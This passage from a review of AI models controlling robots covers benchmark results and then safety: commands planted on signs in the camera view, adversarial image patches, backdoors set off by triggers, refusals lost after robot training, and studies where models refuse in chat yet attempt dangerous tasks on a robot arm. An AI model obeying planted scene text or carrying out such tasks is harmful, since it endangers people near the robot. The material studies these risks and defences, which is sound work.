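| Astra reviews four of π0.5's movements at a time | 25.8% |
| Astra alone, after studying demonstrations | 29.7% |
| Astra reviews π0.5's movements, after studying demonstrations | 54.2% |

The first two rows test fairly directly the effect of a restricted interface between a planner and a controller. Astra added nothing when it could communicate with π0.5 only through written subgoals, but the pair did better than either model alone when Astra could inspect and change the proposed movements. This supports the complaint that a planner like SayCan's cannot pass on enough in words. But the improvement came from a better connection between two separate models, so it is not evidence for combining them into one model.

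The command format also mattered. Joint angles lowered Astra's success in this study and on RoboLab. *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports 20.0% success with joint angles, a drop of 23 points, and concludes that Astra's skill does not come mainly from knowledge of how robots move. Its skill seems to lie in predicting where a gripper should go, while conventional software moves the gripper there.

The implied score without joint angles is about 43%, less than half of Galbot's 98% on the same benchmark. The two groups used different sets of tasks and different software around the model, so a single success rate for Astra on RoboLab means little without a description of the set-up.

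Extra time had the largest effect. With demonstrations to study and up to ten times the usual number of steps, Astra reached 81.9% on RoboDojo. It could detect a failed grasp and try again. But an attempt took more than three hours on average, and many real tasks don't allow repeated failures. In one simulated attempt, the robot knocked over a cup early on and couldn't recover the spilled liquid, even with extra steps.

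### What general-purpose models do well and badly

*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four general-purpose models with the same control software on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark. The next table compares them with the two highest-ranked robot policies. Scores run from 0 to 1, with credit for partial progress.

| Controller | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | Manipulation |
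|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Paimon (robot policy) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied (robot policy) | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Three of the four general-purpose models followed instructions better than either policy, and all four were clearly worse at tasks such as pouring and scooping. Many VLAs have the opposite weakness. They can move competently but towards the wrong object.

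*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined Astra's individual actions on 12 benchmarks. Astra had to write down what each action was meant to achieve, and another copy of Astra then judged the result. Half of the successful attempts included at least one failed action, so Astra often recovered from mistakes. But it recovered from only about a third of alignment failures, such as missing a socket by a few millimetres. Most failed grasps went wrong just as the gripper closed on the correct object.

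Only 0.2% of failed actions involved the wrong choice of object, order or category. This figure somewhat understates such errors, because the judge compared each action with Astra's own stated intention. If Astra misunderstood the user and acted on that misunderstanding, the judge would not count the action as a wrong choice. The instruction-following scores from RoboColiseum are better evidence of whether Astra understood the user.

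Contact is the main difficulty on real robots too. In *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) built matching real and simulated versions of 16 household tasks.

| What the task requires | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a grip and aligning an object | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Controlling force while keeping the same contact | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Controlling force while changing grip, as in unscrewing a cap | 0% | 0% |

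Each task had only three trials per setting, but the decline is too steep to be an accident. Other real-robot results agree. The study with the RoboDojo table above reports 17 successes in 18 attempts at moving rigid objects and none in 11 attempts at inserting a plug. Zhou and colleagues measured an overall success rate of 40% on their real tasks and 11.1% on simulated tasks designed to require precise rotation and careful motion.

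### Progress between models

Anthropic used LIBERO and Galbot used RoboLab, and they gave the models different software and feedback. The gap between Anthropic's 5.5% in July and Galbot's 98% in September therefore doesn't show that direct control was nearly solved in two months. Scores can vary a great deal even for similar tasks. In RoboColiseum, all four general-purpose models scored zero at stacking bowls because they could not grip the rims. In another study, the same four models stacked bowls on a real robot in at least 70% of trials.

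*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) is a better measure of progress because it kept the robot, tasks and interface the same. It tested nine models on six RoboDojo tasks with a real two-armed robot, allowing each model at most 40 moves per attempt. The best models scored between 45% and 48%, mostly for partial progress. From July to October 2026, the record score doubled about every 54 days (95% confidence interval 36 to 60 days). The cost of the cheapest completed subtask fell by a factor of 6.2.

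This rate cannot continue on the same test, because the score can double only once more without exceeding 100%. The researchers think many attempts failed because the model ran out of moves, and that a larger allowance would raise the scores. Standing bottles upright was an exception. Across 180 attempts by the nine models, only six got even one bottle upright.

The newest model used to control a robot in these studies is Gemini 4 Argon, released in October. Du and colleagues also tested Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, but only as a judge of recorded actions. It correctly identified both the outcome and the type of failure 71% of the time, about as often as Astra.

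### One general model or a separate controller

In interviews with Williams, Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich said that one large model could become very good at both reasoning and movement, but Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that models like Astra would take over. Shen said they are slow, react poorly to sudden changes and are too large to run on a robot. A robot that depended on such a model would also need a smaller one on board in case the internet connection failed.

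The case for one model rests partly on data. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) argues that the variety of robot recordings limits what a VLA can do in unfamiliar situations, and that collecting robot data on the scale of a general model's training data would be expensive. Astra's lead over hybrid control on new multi-step tasks in RoboCasa fits this view. Leet and colleagues also expect that general-purpose models, which are quickly improving in scores, speed and cost, may one day match specialised ones.

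Speed is a serious obstacle to this, at least for tasks that cannot wait several seconds for the next command. Berman and colleagues estimate that models would have to become about a hundred times faster to balance a robot directly. Cost is another obstacle. At the rough rate of one dollar per million tokens used in one of the Astra studies, Galbot's direct attempts on RoboDojo cost about 23 dollars each and its hybrid attempts about 12.

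Faster hardware would not necessarily fix the problems with contact. Galbot tested whether Astra could turn an object already in a robot hand, with the physics paused while Astra computed its response. Astra kept a box in its grip but turned it too slowly, and was close enough to the target angle only 4% of the time. A controller trained for that task was close enough 64% of the time.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because what researchers call direct control already includes a separate controller, software that calculates the joint angles and drives the motors. The disagreement is about how much more a robot needs. On a real humanoid, Astra used the manufacturer's walking controller, with no learned policy for the task between the two, and reached its destination in all three attempts. This works when the existing controller can handle the fast part of the job, as with walking,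 but no such controller is available for most work with the fingers.

*ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a compromise in a model with 552 billion parameters. The model's large backbone stays frozen during robot training and runs once for each chunk of movement, and a small action head turns its output into commands. The robot doesn't have to wait for the backbone before every command, but a model this large still has to run on computers outside the robot.

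## Risks when inputs and outputs are less restricted

A general-purpose model that controls an arm directly can attempt far more actions than a planner that picks from a list of skills, including actions nobody wants. Designers restricted the older interfaces mainly because more open ones didn't work well enough, but the restrictions also made those robots easier to check.

### What each restriction did for safety

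A robot that can apply each of 20 skills to 30 objects has 600 possible commands. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each could check them all in 20 hours and delete the dangerous ones. RT-2's seven movement values, with 256 settings each, allow about 7 × 10^16 commands for a single step. A computer that checked a billion of these a second would need more than two years, and a task takes dozens of steps.

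The count exaggerates the difference in one respect, because nobody would check each setting separately. Neighbouring settings produce almost the same movement, and a limit on speed or reach rules out vast numbers at once. It is harder to judge whether a movement of a few millimetres is safe, because that depends on what the gripper is holding and who is nearby. Whole skills have this problem to a lesser degree. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a power bank, which a robot can safely put on a tray but not on a hob. If every command also named one of 30 destinations, the list would grow to 18,000 entries, which software could still check in full.

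SayCan wrote out its next step before the robot moved, so a person could read "pick up the sponge" and stop the robot if that step was wrong. RT-2 outputs a string of eight numbers that shows where the gripper will go next but not why. Some newer models write a plan first, but their movements do not always follow it.

The third restriction was that SayCan's language model received only text, not camera images, so the robot could not take orders from a note left on the counter. In a model that takes camera images as input, the note enters the same sequence as the user's request, and the robot might follow it as an instruction.

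A less restricted interface is not always more dangerous. General-purpose models did far better with a learned policy than with direct control, so Berman and colleagues conclude that a safety test of the model alone will understate what it can do when connected to a good controller.

### Instructions hidden in the scene

A robot that works among people has to obey some of the writing it sees. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes three signs that all tell a car to turn right. One leads it round a roadblock, one belongs to a car park, and a malicious one leads it off a cliff. The model receives all three as pixels, with nothing to mark who put them there. An agent would miss real warnings if it ignored every sign, but obeying every sign would let anyone who put one up direct it.

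Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, measured how often a sign could override an agent's task. In simulation, their signs succeeded in up to 72.8% of cases with a drone choosing where to land, 81.8% with a driving agent and 95.5% with a drone that tracks objects. On a real robotic vehicle, the rate reached at least 87%. These are the best results for signs the group optimised beforehand by querying the target model. Simpler signs could fail. One driving agent, built on GPT-4o, stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed, and obeyed the sign only after the group changed its appearance.

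Chang and colleagues had seven VLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, plan household tasks and picture edits from images that contained either useful warnings or misleading text. Many could read the text but hardly used it in their plans. Those with better spatial perception did respond to it, but they followed misleading text more readily than useful warnings. The study counted any shift of the plan towards the text's goal as a success. Because this measure is lenient, the results are better evidence of which text a model favours than of how often a robot would do something dangerous.

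Six existing defences made the agents miss too many legitimate warnings. The group's own defence works partly by restoring the boundary between perception and decision-making that the single sequence had removed. It preserved more than 95% of the useful cues and let through about 3% of the misleading ones.

The agents in these tests used general-purpose VLMs, which are good at reading text in images. A VLA might be harder to command with a sign, because robot training can destroy its ability to read, as it seems to have done in OpenVLA. But a robot that can't read would also miss the warning on a bottle of cleaning fluid. Models like GPT-6 Astra, which control a robot directly and can still read, are probably the most vulnerable to written commands. *Extended to Reality* (2026) broadens the attack from flat pictures to text on real objects, which anyone with access to the room could add.

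### Patterns that change the movement

A printed pattern in the camera's view, even one without readable text, can change the vectors that the model computes from the image and therefore the robot's movement. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) describes patterns designed to push a VLA's movements as far as possible from the normal ones, and reports effects in both digital and physical tests. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents patterns that require no knowledge of the model's architecture or of the robot. They substantially raised the failure rate of leading VLAs on the simulated LIBERO tasks, though a defence from the same group restored much of the lost performance. These simulated failures don't show that an attacker can make a real arm perform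 a chosen harmful movement.

Conventional vision systems have the same weakness. Burbano and colleagues cite earlier attacks that misled lane detection with marks on the road and fed false points to laser scanners. The newer design gives a disturbance more ways to reach the motors. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a disturbance in any of a VLA's inputs can affect its movements. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) add that defences built for images alone or language alone may miss a scene or instruction that becomes dangerous only when the model turns it into movement.

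Other attacks plant a hidden behaviour during training that a trigger later sets off. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists one that exploits action chunks and one that exploits flow matching. Action chunks are a natural target because the robot may move for up to a second before the model sees a new image. According to the survey, both attacks were tested only in simulation.

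### Refusals after robot training

Robot demonstrations almost always show an operator doing what the instruction asks, so a model trained on them gets few or no examples of refusal. If the model outputs only movements, it also can't refuse in words, and the closest it can come is to stand still or withdraw its arm.

Robot training can also remove a model's ability to refuse in words. *LangForce* reports that a standard VLA built on Qwen3-VL could no longer hold a coherent conversation after it learned to act, even on text-only prompts. A training objective that forced the model's movements to depend on the instruction preserved its ability to converse.

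Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, looked for the same kind of loss inside the network. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones using the model's internal vectors. A score of 1 means the probe always ranks a harmful instruction above a harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores were close to 1 on the original language models and VLMs. After robot training, the score for instructions that only implied harm was 0.27 lower in OpenVLA-OFT and 0.20 lower in π0.5. For instructions that stated harm outright, the score in π0.5 was only 0.03 lower.

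The information may survive in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. A classifier that only counted words also scored at least 0.97, so the probes may have relied partly on vocabulary. But every model received the same sentences, so vocabulary alone cannot explain the drop.

Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks and then gave them dangerous tasks that needed almost the same movements, such as inserting an object into a power socket instead of a harmless slot. As the models improved at the safe tasks, they also improved at the dangerous ones. In simulation, π0 eventually completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. Harm became imminent in 61% of its dangerous attempts, so many of its failures were clumsy attempts rather than refusals. On a real arm, with harmless stand-ins for the hazards and a soft mannequin in place of a child,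 π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones.

The group then added an equal number of generated examples in which the robot approaches a dangerous task and withdraws. On the real arm, π0 completed only 0.4% of the dangerous tasks, and its success on safe ones stayed about the same, at 47.4%. Much of the problem therefore seems to lie in the training data, which developers can change. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved pairs of tasks that look alike, such as handing a baby a safe or an unsafe object. The model may have learned what dangerous scenes usually look like without learning to judge consequences.

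Together, the two studies show that the internal signs of harm weaken and that ordinary robot training does not teach a model to decline harmful requests. Neither study compares how often the same model refuses before and after robot training.

### Refusing in chat and complying on the robot

Refusals can also disappear without further training. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) kept the models the same and changed only the interface. They tested seven general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on five unsafe requests: stab a doll, heat a can of compressed air, put a screwdriver in a toaster, put a lithium battery pack in water, and combine two cleaning products that must not be mixed. The next table shows how often the models refused, with the robot interfaces tested in simulation.

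| What the model does | Refused |
|---|---|
| Answers a user who asks for instructions | 73% |
| Writes a plan after being told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Writes a program that calls pick-and-place functions | 25% |
| Commands gripper positions from camera images | 19% |
| The same, with a written list of the objects | 18% |
| Commands joint angles from camera images | 19% |

The second and fifth rows are the fairest comparison. In both, the model had the objects' identities and worked on the premise that it controlled a robot, so failure to recognise the objects cannot explain the drop. The model that wrote a program received no images and could use only a small set of functions, yet it refused barely more often than the models that controlled the arm directly. The drop seems to come from the switch to carrying out a task, regardless of the form of the commands.

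Tests on a real two-armed robot gave similar results. Six models controlled the gripper's position and refused 18% of 612 trials. Three of them also controlled the joints and refused 41% of 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol had refused 100% and 76% of the text requests but refused none of their 201 robot trials.

Refusal rates differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With gripper control on the real robot, the models refused to stab the doll in 70 of 118 trials, but they refused the tasks with the can and the battery pack in only 8 of 254 and the toaster task in none of 120. The doll is also the least clear case, since stabbing one hurts nobody, and both Claude models in the study had agreed to it in every chat with a user. It is informative because the responses were inconsistent. When GPT-5.6 Sol had the list of objects, it refused the request in every text sample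 but attempted the stabbing in every simulated trial with the arm.

Sun and colleagues read the transcripts from the real robot to find out why models accepted dangerous tasks. The model often misidentified an object. In other cases it read the label but did not infer the danger. Claude Fable 5.1 read the names of both cleaning products in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to combine them in 18 of those. None of the 174 transcripts in which a model agreed to heat the can mentioned pressure, fire or an explosion, although the same models cited these dangers in text.

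The study used one wording per request and few trials per model and task, and an AI model labelled the simulated results. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain the drop, because it was large and also appeared on hardware.

A model can refuse a request in one conversation and comply in another. *BadRobot* (2024) describes agents that refuse in words but carry out the action anyway. These agents, including one based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave a spoken reply and an action together, and the action could break safety rules even when the words were harmless. Putting words and movements in one sequence does not rule this out, because a movement need not depend on the text before it, whether that text is a plan or a refusal.

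### Harm spread over harmless steps

Some requests are harmful only because of their purpose, such as turning on a stove to burn someone. Karne and Balaji added a reason to each of five simulated kitchen tasks. The harmful reasons implied the harm, stated it as a fact or announced it bluntly. The first row of the next table shows how often π0.5 completed the task, and the other rows show how often three text filters and human annotators recognised the instruction as harmful.

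| | Harmless reason | Harm implied | Harm stated | Harm announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 completes the task | 97% | 95% | 97% | 95% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 6% | 33% | 92% |
| WildGuard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 2% | 94% |
| Human annotators | 10% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

The stated purpose did not change what the robot did. OpenVLA-OFT failed in all 560 trials that included a reason, whether the reason was harmful or harmless, because it could not handle the extra sentence. Tests that used only harmful requests would therefore have given it a perfect safety score.

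The filters relied on people stating harmful aims openly, as they often do in chat. The annotators' results show that these aims were not especially obscure when they were only implied.

A harmful goal can also arise from several requests or steps that are each harmless by themselves. More of the evidence for this comes from agents that operate computers than from robots. *AgentHazard* (2026) provides tests in which every action is plausible by itself and only the sequence does damage. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) finds that such agents' safety behaviour is concentrated in their first few steps, and that dividing a task among several agents weakens it further. The robot transcripts fit this pattern. Of the 214 refusals that Sun and colleagues recorded on the real robot, only 12 came after the robot had started. In 11 of those 12, the first image had already shown the hazard, so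 the models apparently checked for danger at the beginning and seldom again.

A dangerous plan is also harder to spot when the output is a series of movements rather than steps written in words. A reviewer of SayCan's plan could see "pick up the bleach" followed by "go to the child's room", but in a record of small changes in gripper position, no single entry looks wrong.

### Discrimination and accidents in ordinary use

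A robot can treat people badly even when nobody attacks it or asks it for anything harmful. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) used SayCan's method to test how two language models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, would choose among a robot's options for different people. They ran the test without a robot, describing a person in the prompt and comparing the probabilities of a few fixed answers, such as low, medium or high risk.

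When asked to assess people for a security robot, Mistral 7B assigned a probability of at least 70% to "high risk" if the person was described as Palestinian, Muslim or Middle Eastern. When asked how much a factory robot could trust a person described as mute, GPT-3.5 assigned a probability of more than 70% to "low". Both models also tended to give a low rescue priority to people from socially dominant groups, such as cisgender men, so the bias did not always run against disadvantaged groups.

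The same group asked four chatbots from December 2023 to judge 31 harmful tasks for a robot. Each rated between 1 and 10 of the tasks acceptable, and all four accepted taking away a person's mobility aid. These models are out of date, so the counts are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still relevant because it shows discrimination in a system that could only choose from a short list.

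Cameras make discrimination harder to avoid. A text-only planner has information about someone's skin colour or age only if the prompt mentions it, but a model that reads images has it whenever the person is in view. Hundt and colleagues, in earlier work summarised by Azeem and colleagues, tested a robot algorithm that used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The algorithm picked women as doctors significantly less often than men and recognised Black people as "human" less often than people of other races.

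More recent VLMs have similar biases. *Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) tested five VLMs for bias by gender, race, age and skin tone. On a scale where 0 means no bias, the least biased model scored 98. A model's explanations may not reveal its bias. In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025), VLMs assigned occupations to faces. Race and gender skewed their choices, but most of their explanations cited neutral features such as a thoughtful expression. Both studies tested answers to questions, so it is not yet known how far these biases affect the movements of a robot built on such a model.

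Ordinary accidents come from simpler mistakes, such as misjudging where an object is. When Berman and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 steer a real four-legged robot, the model recognised a small bin ahead but wrongly judged it to be out of the way, and the robot walked into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and steered towards the door until the researchers stopped the robot.

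Robots may also act without a meaningful instruction. In the *LIBERO-PRO* example, a robot given meaningless letters instead of an instruction still made almost the same movement as usual. In a home, a misheard remark might similarly start a task. SayCan, by contrast, could choose "done" and stay where it was.

### Which risks depend on the shared stream

Separating the language model from the controller creates additional errors. In *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial robots in which a large language model interprets the user and a smaller component turns its output into actions from a list. They looked for movements that nobody had requested across 133,400 trials. Sometimes the language model interpreted an innocent remark as a request. In other cases it interpreted the user correctly, but the smaller component treated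 part of its reply as a command.

On one humanoid, the Unitree G1, the group could trigger 94.1% of the listed actions without asking for them. An action counted if at least one such input triggered it again in at least one of six repeat trials, so the figure is not the share of attempts that worked. Another robot, the Unitree Go2, normally asks for confirmation before leaping forward, but the group got it to leap without asking first. A third, the Booster K1, performed several actions in a row although its design allows one per request. The fixed lists confined these robots to actions their makers had built in, but those included a forward leap and, on the G1, a punch.

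A model that understands language can also avoid harm in ways that a plain controller can't, such as asking which cup someone means or explaining why it has stopped. In half of its toaster trials with joint control on the real robot, GPT-6 Astra refused because it could not confirm that the toaster was unplugged and cool. Someone reviewing a skill list could only allow or forbid the toaster in advance. But other results from the same study show that models do not yet use these abilities reliably.

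The next table considers each risk for a system like SayCan whose list of skills someone has checked.

| Risk | Would the older design prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Orders on signs | yes, because the language model sees no images |
| Patterns that disturb the camera image | no, but the list limits what the robot can do in response |
| Refusals lost through robot training | yes, because the language model does not train on movements |
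| Refusals lost between chat and control | probably not, since models that could only call a few functions also rarely refused |
| Harmless steps that add up to harm | no, though a written plan makes them easier to notice |
| Discrimination | no, as the tests with SayCan's method show |

Keeping images away from the language model protects against misleading signs, but it is not enough to split the system into one part that writes commands and another that carries them out. Burbano and colleagues used signs to mislead agents that all wrote a text command before moving. The signs changed the command, and the rest of the system carried it out.

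Two risks belong mainly to the newer design. Robot training can weaken a model's ability to recognize harm, and a disturbance in any input can reach the motors without producing any text that someone could read. Neither risk requires words and movements to share a vocabulary, since π0 and π0.5, which supplied much of the evidence, produce movements with a separate action head. Both risks come from training one system to go from images and instructions to movement, so adding an action head does not remove them.

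## Limiting what an open interface can do

A request passes through several stages before it reaches a robot's motors, and developers can add a safeguard at each one. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* lists several that Google DeepMind combines: reasoning about safety before the model acts, respectful dialogue with people, and low-level systems that avoid collisions. Such safeguards are much better at preventing collisions than at preventing harm from a gentle, well-executed movement, such as handing a care-home resident the wrong medicine.

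### Marking the source of each token

A robot in a care home gets standing rules from its operator (the care home) and requests from its user (a resident). Its cameras also pick up the scene, including labels, notes and signs. All of this enters one token sequence, with no record of who wrote what.

The software that assembles the prompt has this information for most tokens. It can put marker tokens around each segment, or add a learned source vector to every token, much as Gato adds a vector for each patch's position:

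input vector = content + position + source.

The marks have no useful effect until the model learns to treat each one differently. Its training data must include conflicts, such as a request that breaks an operator's rule or a note that orders the robot to do something else, each paired with the correct response. Developers already train chat models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's and to treat retrieved documents as information rather than as instructions. Robot recordings rarely contain such conflicts, so someone would have to stage or generate them.

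One workable rule is that the robot may become more cautious because of what it sees, but may take new tasks only from the user or operator. A "wet floor" sign could then slow the robot down, while a note with instructions to empty the medicine cupboard would have no effect. However, anyone could bring the robot to a halt with a written warning. The rule also doesn't protect against false information, such as a wrong label on a bottle, because the label contains no instruction to ignore and the robot has to rely on labels to do its job.

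Pictures make the sources harder to separate. If a user sends a photograph of a laid table through an app, the software can mark it as an instruction. But the photograph may also show a note on the fridge, and the patches containing the note get the same mark as the rest. If the user holds the photograph up to the robot's camera, it arrives as part of the scene and has no authority. Yet a robot that responds to gestures, as GPT-Policy does, has to take some instructions from its cameras. A user can also ask the robot to follow the recipe on a packet, which gives authority to text in the scene. In these cases the software cannot decide in advance which patches contain an instruction, so the model has to infer it, and an attacker can try to mislead the model.

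Even correct marks do not guarantee anything, because every transformer layer mixes vectors from different positions. Blocking attention to the scene would prevent this mixing, but then the robot could not find the bottle.

### Training a model to avoid unsafe movements

The best-known safety training for VLAs is the method of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*. They define what counts as unsafe, search for situations that provoke unsafe behaviour, and then train the model by trial and error. Besides a reward for completing the task, the model receives a cost for each violation:

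maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ b.

Training turns the limit b into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

objective = average reward − λ × (average cost − b).

When the average cost exceeds b, training raises λ. Suppose a shortcut past a fragile vase adds one point of reward and two points of cost. Taking the shortcut increases the reward minus λ times the cost only while λ is below 0.5.

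On mobile manipulation tasks, Zhang and colleagues reduced the cost of violations by 83.58%, leaving about a sixth of it, and raised task performance by 3.85%. The limit b applies to the average cost per run, so if b = 1, a robot that has 99 harmless runs and one run with a cost of 100 still meets it exactly.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises this kind of training for leaving some violations in place or making the robot too cautious. It trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still avoid a violation, a stricter test than whether it is violating a limit now. For example, an arm that moves at 0.5 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs about 6 centimetres to stop, so if it is moving towards a wall 3 centimetres away, it can no longer avoid hitting it. Training rewards progress on the task while the network estimates that the robot can avoid a violation,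 but rewards only recovery when the robot gets close to the point where it can't.

Compared with SafeVLA across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA had a 57% lower safety cost on average and a success rate 0.13 higher. If this reduction and SafeVLA's own reduction applied to the same tasks, about 7% of the original cost would remain. The costs used in training come partly from a VLM that scores scenes against a written rubric. This reduces human labelling, but training does not penalize hazards that the VLM misses.

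Trial and error is dangerous on a real robot. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* notes that physical trials are expensive and that unsafe exploration has consequences that bad text does not. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids this by training the policy inside a video model that predicts progress and the risk of collision. The method can penalise only the dangers that the video model predicts.

### Written rules and the ASIMOV tests

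A developer can set a penalty for breaking a vase, but household dangers are too varied to penalize one by one, so Google DeepMind has also tried written rules and tests of common sense. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), a VLM receives a scene, some context and an instruction, and judges whether the instruction is desirable. The score is the share of its judgements that agree with people's. The study repeats the test with a "constitution" of written rules in the prompt, and examines how specific such rules should be. A general rule against harming people doesn't specify which tablets would harm a particular resident, but a rule as specific as never touching medicine prevents useful work.

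The first *Gemini Robotics* (2025) report used questions from the ASIMOV benchmark both to train and to test its reasoning model. The model scored about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) built a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* They started from American hospital reports, such as one about a three-year-old who had a pill from a grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury and its severity, then judge whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would reduce the risk. Five people answered each question to provide the reference answers. Another part of the benchmark gives the model an operator's rule, such as a 20-kilogram limit on what the robot can lift, and asks it to point to suitable objects in a picture.

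| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likely injury, from text | 92.3% correct (average of three leading models) |
| Recognise whether the risk is severe, from text | 88.7% correct (same average) |
| Judge the effect of an action | 74% correct (top models) |
| Judge the severity after the action | 66% correct (top models) |
| Point only to objects the operator's rule allows | rule broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

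The models were worse at judging actions than at recognising danger, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were much worse at recognising risks in video than in text. In videos of developing accidents, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to intervene usefully was within half a second of the human answer 56% of the time. These results date from September 2025, and newer models probably score higher.

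The last row shows a risk in controlling a robot through operator instructions. A model can treat an operator's rule as fully binding and still break it, because it misjudges which objects the rule covers. In one example, the rule forbade touching anything hot from friction, and the prompt asked for the items that met the constraint. The model correctly identified a smoking section of rope as the danger, but then misread the request and pointed to the rope.

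Jindal and colleagues reduced such errors with only 200 training examples. The examples taught the model to list every object, label each as allowed or forbidden, and then point only to the allowed ones. Further training penalised the model for pointing to a forbidden object. The resulting model broke fewer rules than any other in the comparison. Its reasoning was half as long as before, and its general pointing accuracy did not change significantly.

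These tests score answers and points marked on an image, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model will control a robot arm. Several models that refused dangerous requests in text tried to carry them out when they controlled a robot.

### Restricting the output

If a model writes its movements as tokens, the software can exclude every token that would not continue a valid command. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) does this for a VLM that writes movements in its ordinary vocabulary. A grammar defines what a command looks like, and the software gives any token that doesn't fit a score of minus infinity. The other tokens keep their relative probabilities. This prevents malformed commands and stray words without extra training, but it checks only the form of a command, so a valid command can still drive the gripper into someone's hand.

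Masking can also remove a refusal. Suppose that, after a dangerous request, the model assigns a probability of 60% to a word that begins a refusal, 25% to "128" and 15% to "129". If the grammar allows only numbers, the probabilities become 0%, 62.5% and 37.5%, and the robot moves. To avoid this, a developer can include a token for holding still in the grammar and train the model to use it.

Written plans allow stricter rules, for example that the robot must pick up an object before putting it down. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) excludes any token that cannot lead to a valid plan. With this restriction, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 beat every model on the leaderboard for a test of household action sequences, including GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. These models are now old, but the result shows that restricting a model's output can improve its performance.

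Masking doesn't work on an action head because the head produces continuous numbers. The simplest alternative is to clip any value that exceeds a limit. But if this is done only after training, the robot makes movements that the model never learned to plan around. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) applies the limits while the head is generating the action chunk, in both training and operation, so the head learns to work near them.

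Software should also check the chunk as a whole. At 50 commands a second, a speed limit of 0.25 metres per second allows steps of up to 5 millimetres. Fifty steps of 4 millimetres pass that check but move the gripper 20 centimetres, which is too far if a person's arm is 15 centimetres away. As the braking example showed, a movement can also be harmless now but leave no safe way to continue. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore proposes choosing movements by whether they leave a feasible way to continue.

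### Limits the model cannot change

*VLSA* (2025) objects that trial-and-error training treats safety as one more thing to trade off, so the robot's behaviour still depends on the model's probabilities. It adds a separate layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot runs. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) does the same with a method called ATACOM:

safe command = ψ(proposed command, robot state, constraints).

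The function ψ changes a command that would cross a boundary into one that stays within it. In the simplest case, the gripper is at the edge of its permitted area and the model commands a diagonal movement outwards. ψ removes the outward part, so the gripper slides along the edge. The model needs no retraining. The guarantee holds only if the software has an accurate description of the robot's state and motion, and a formula for each constraint. According to *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025), most robots' control software already contains this description of the robot. Describing people is harder, since they move and have to be detected first.

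A conventional safety controller can also slow or stop the robot when someone comes close. Its minimum distance is roughly

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance.

The minimum separation, before any margin for sensor error, is about 77 centimetres if a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake. A robot that hands things to people has to come closer than that, so it needs limits on force instead. IBF Solutions, a company that advises on machine safety, notes that robots with such limits usually work without fences, so contact can occur.

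These limits should run on a separate controller with its own sensors, and the model should have no means of changing them. This matters most for general-purpose models that control a robot by writing programs, because such a model might otherwise be able to edit the settings. The limits make the robot slower, and it often stops when someone walks past.

The same limits can't stop a robot from delivering the wrong medicine with a harmless-looking movement. If two identical bottles contain different tablets and someone swaps their places on the tray, the robot still makes the same movement at the same speed and with the same force. The safety layer receives the same inputs, so it must allow both deliveries or block both, although one helps the resident and the other could kill her. To distinguish them, the layer would need information about what the bottle contains and who should take it.

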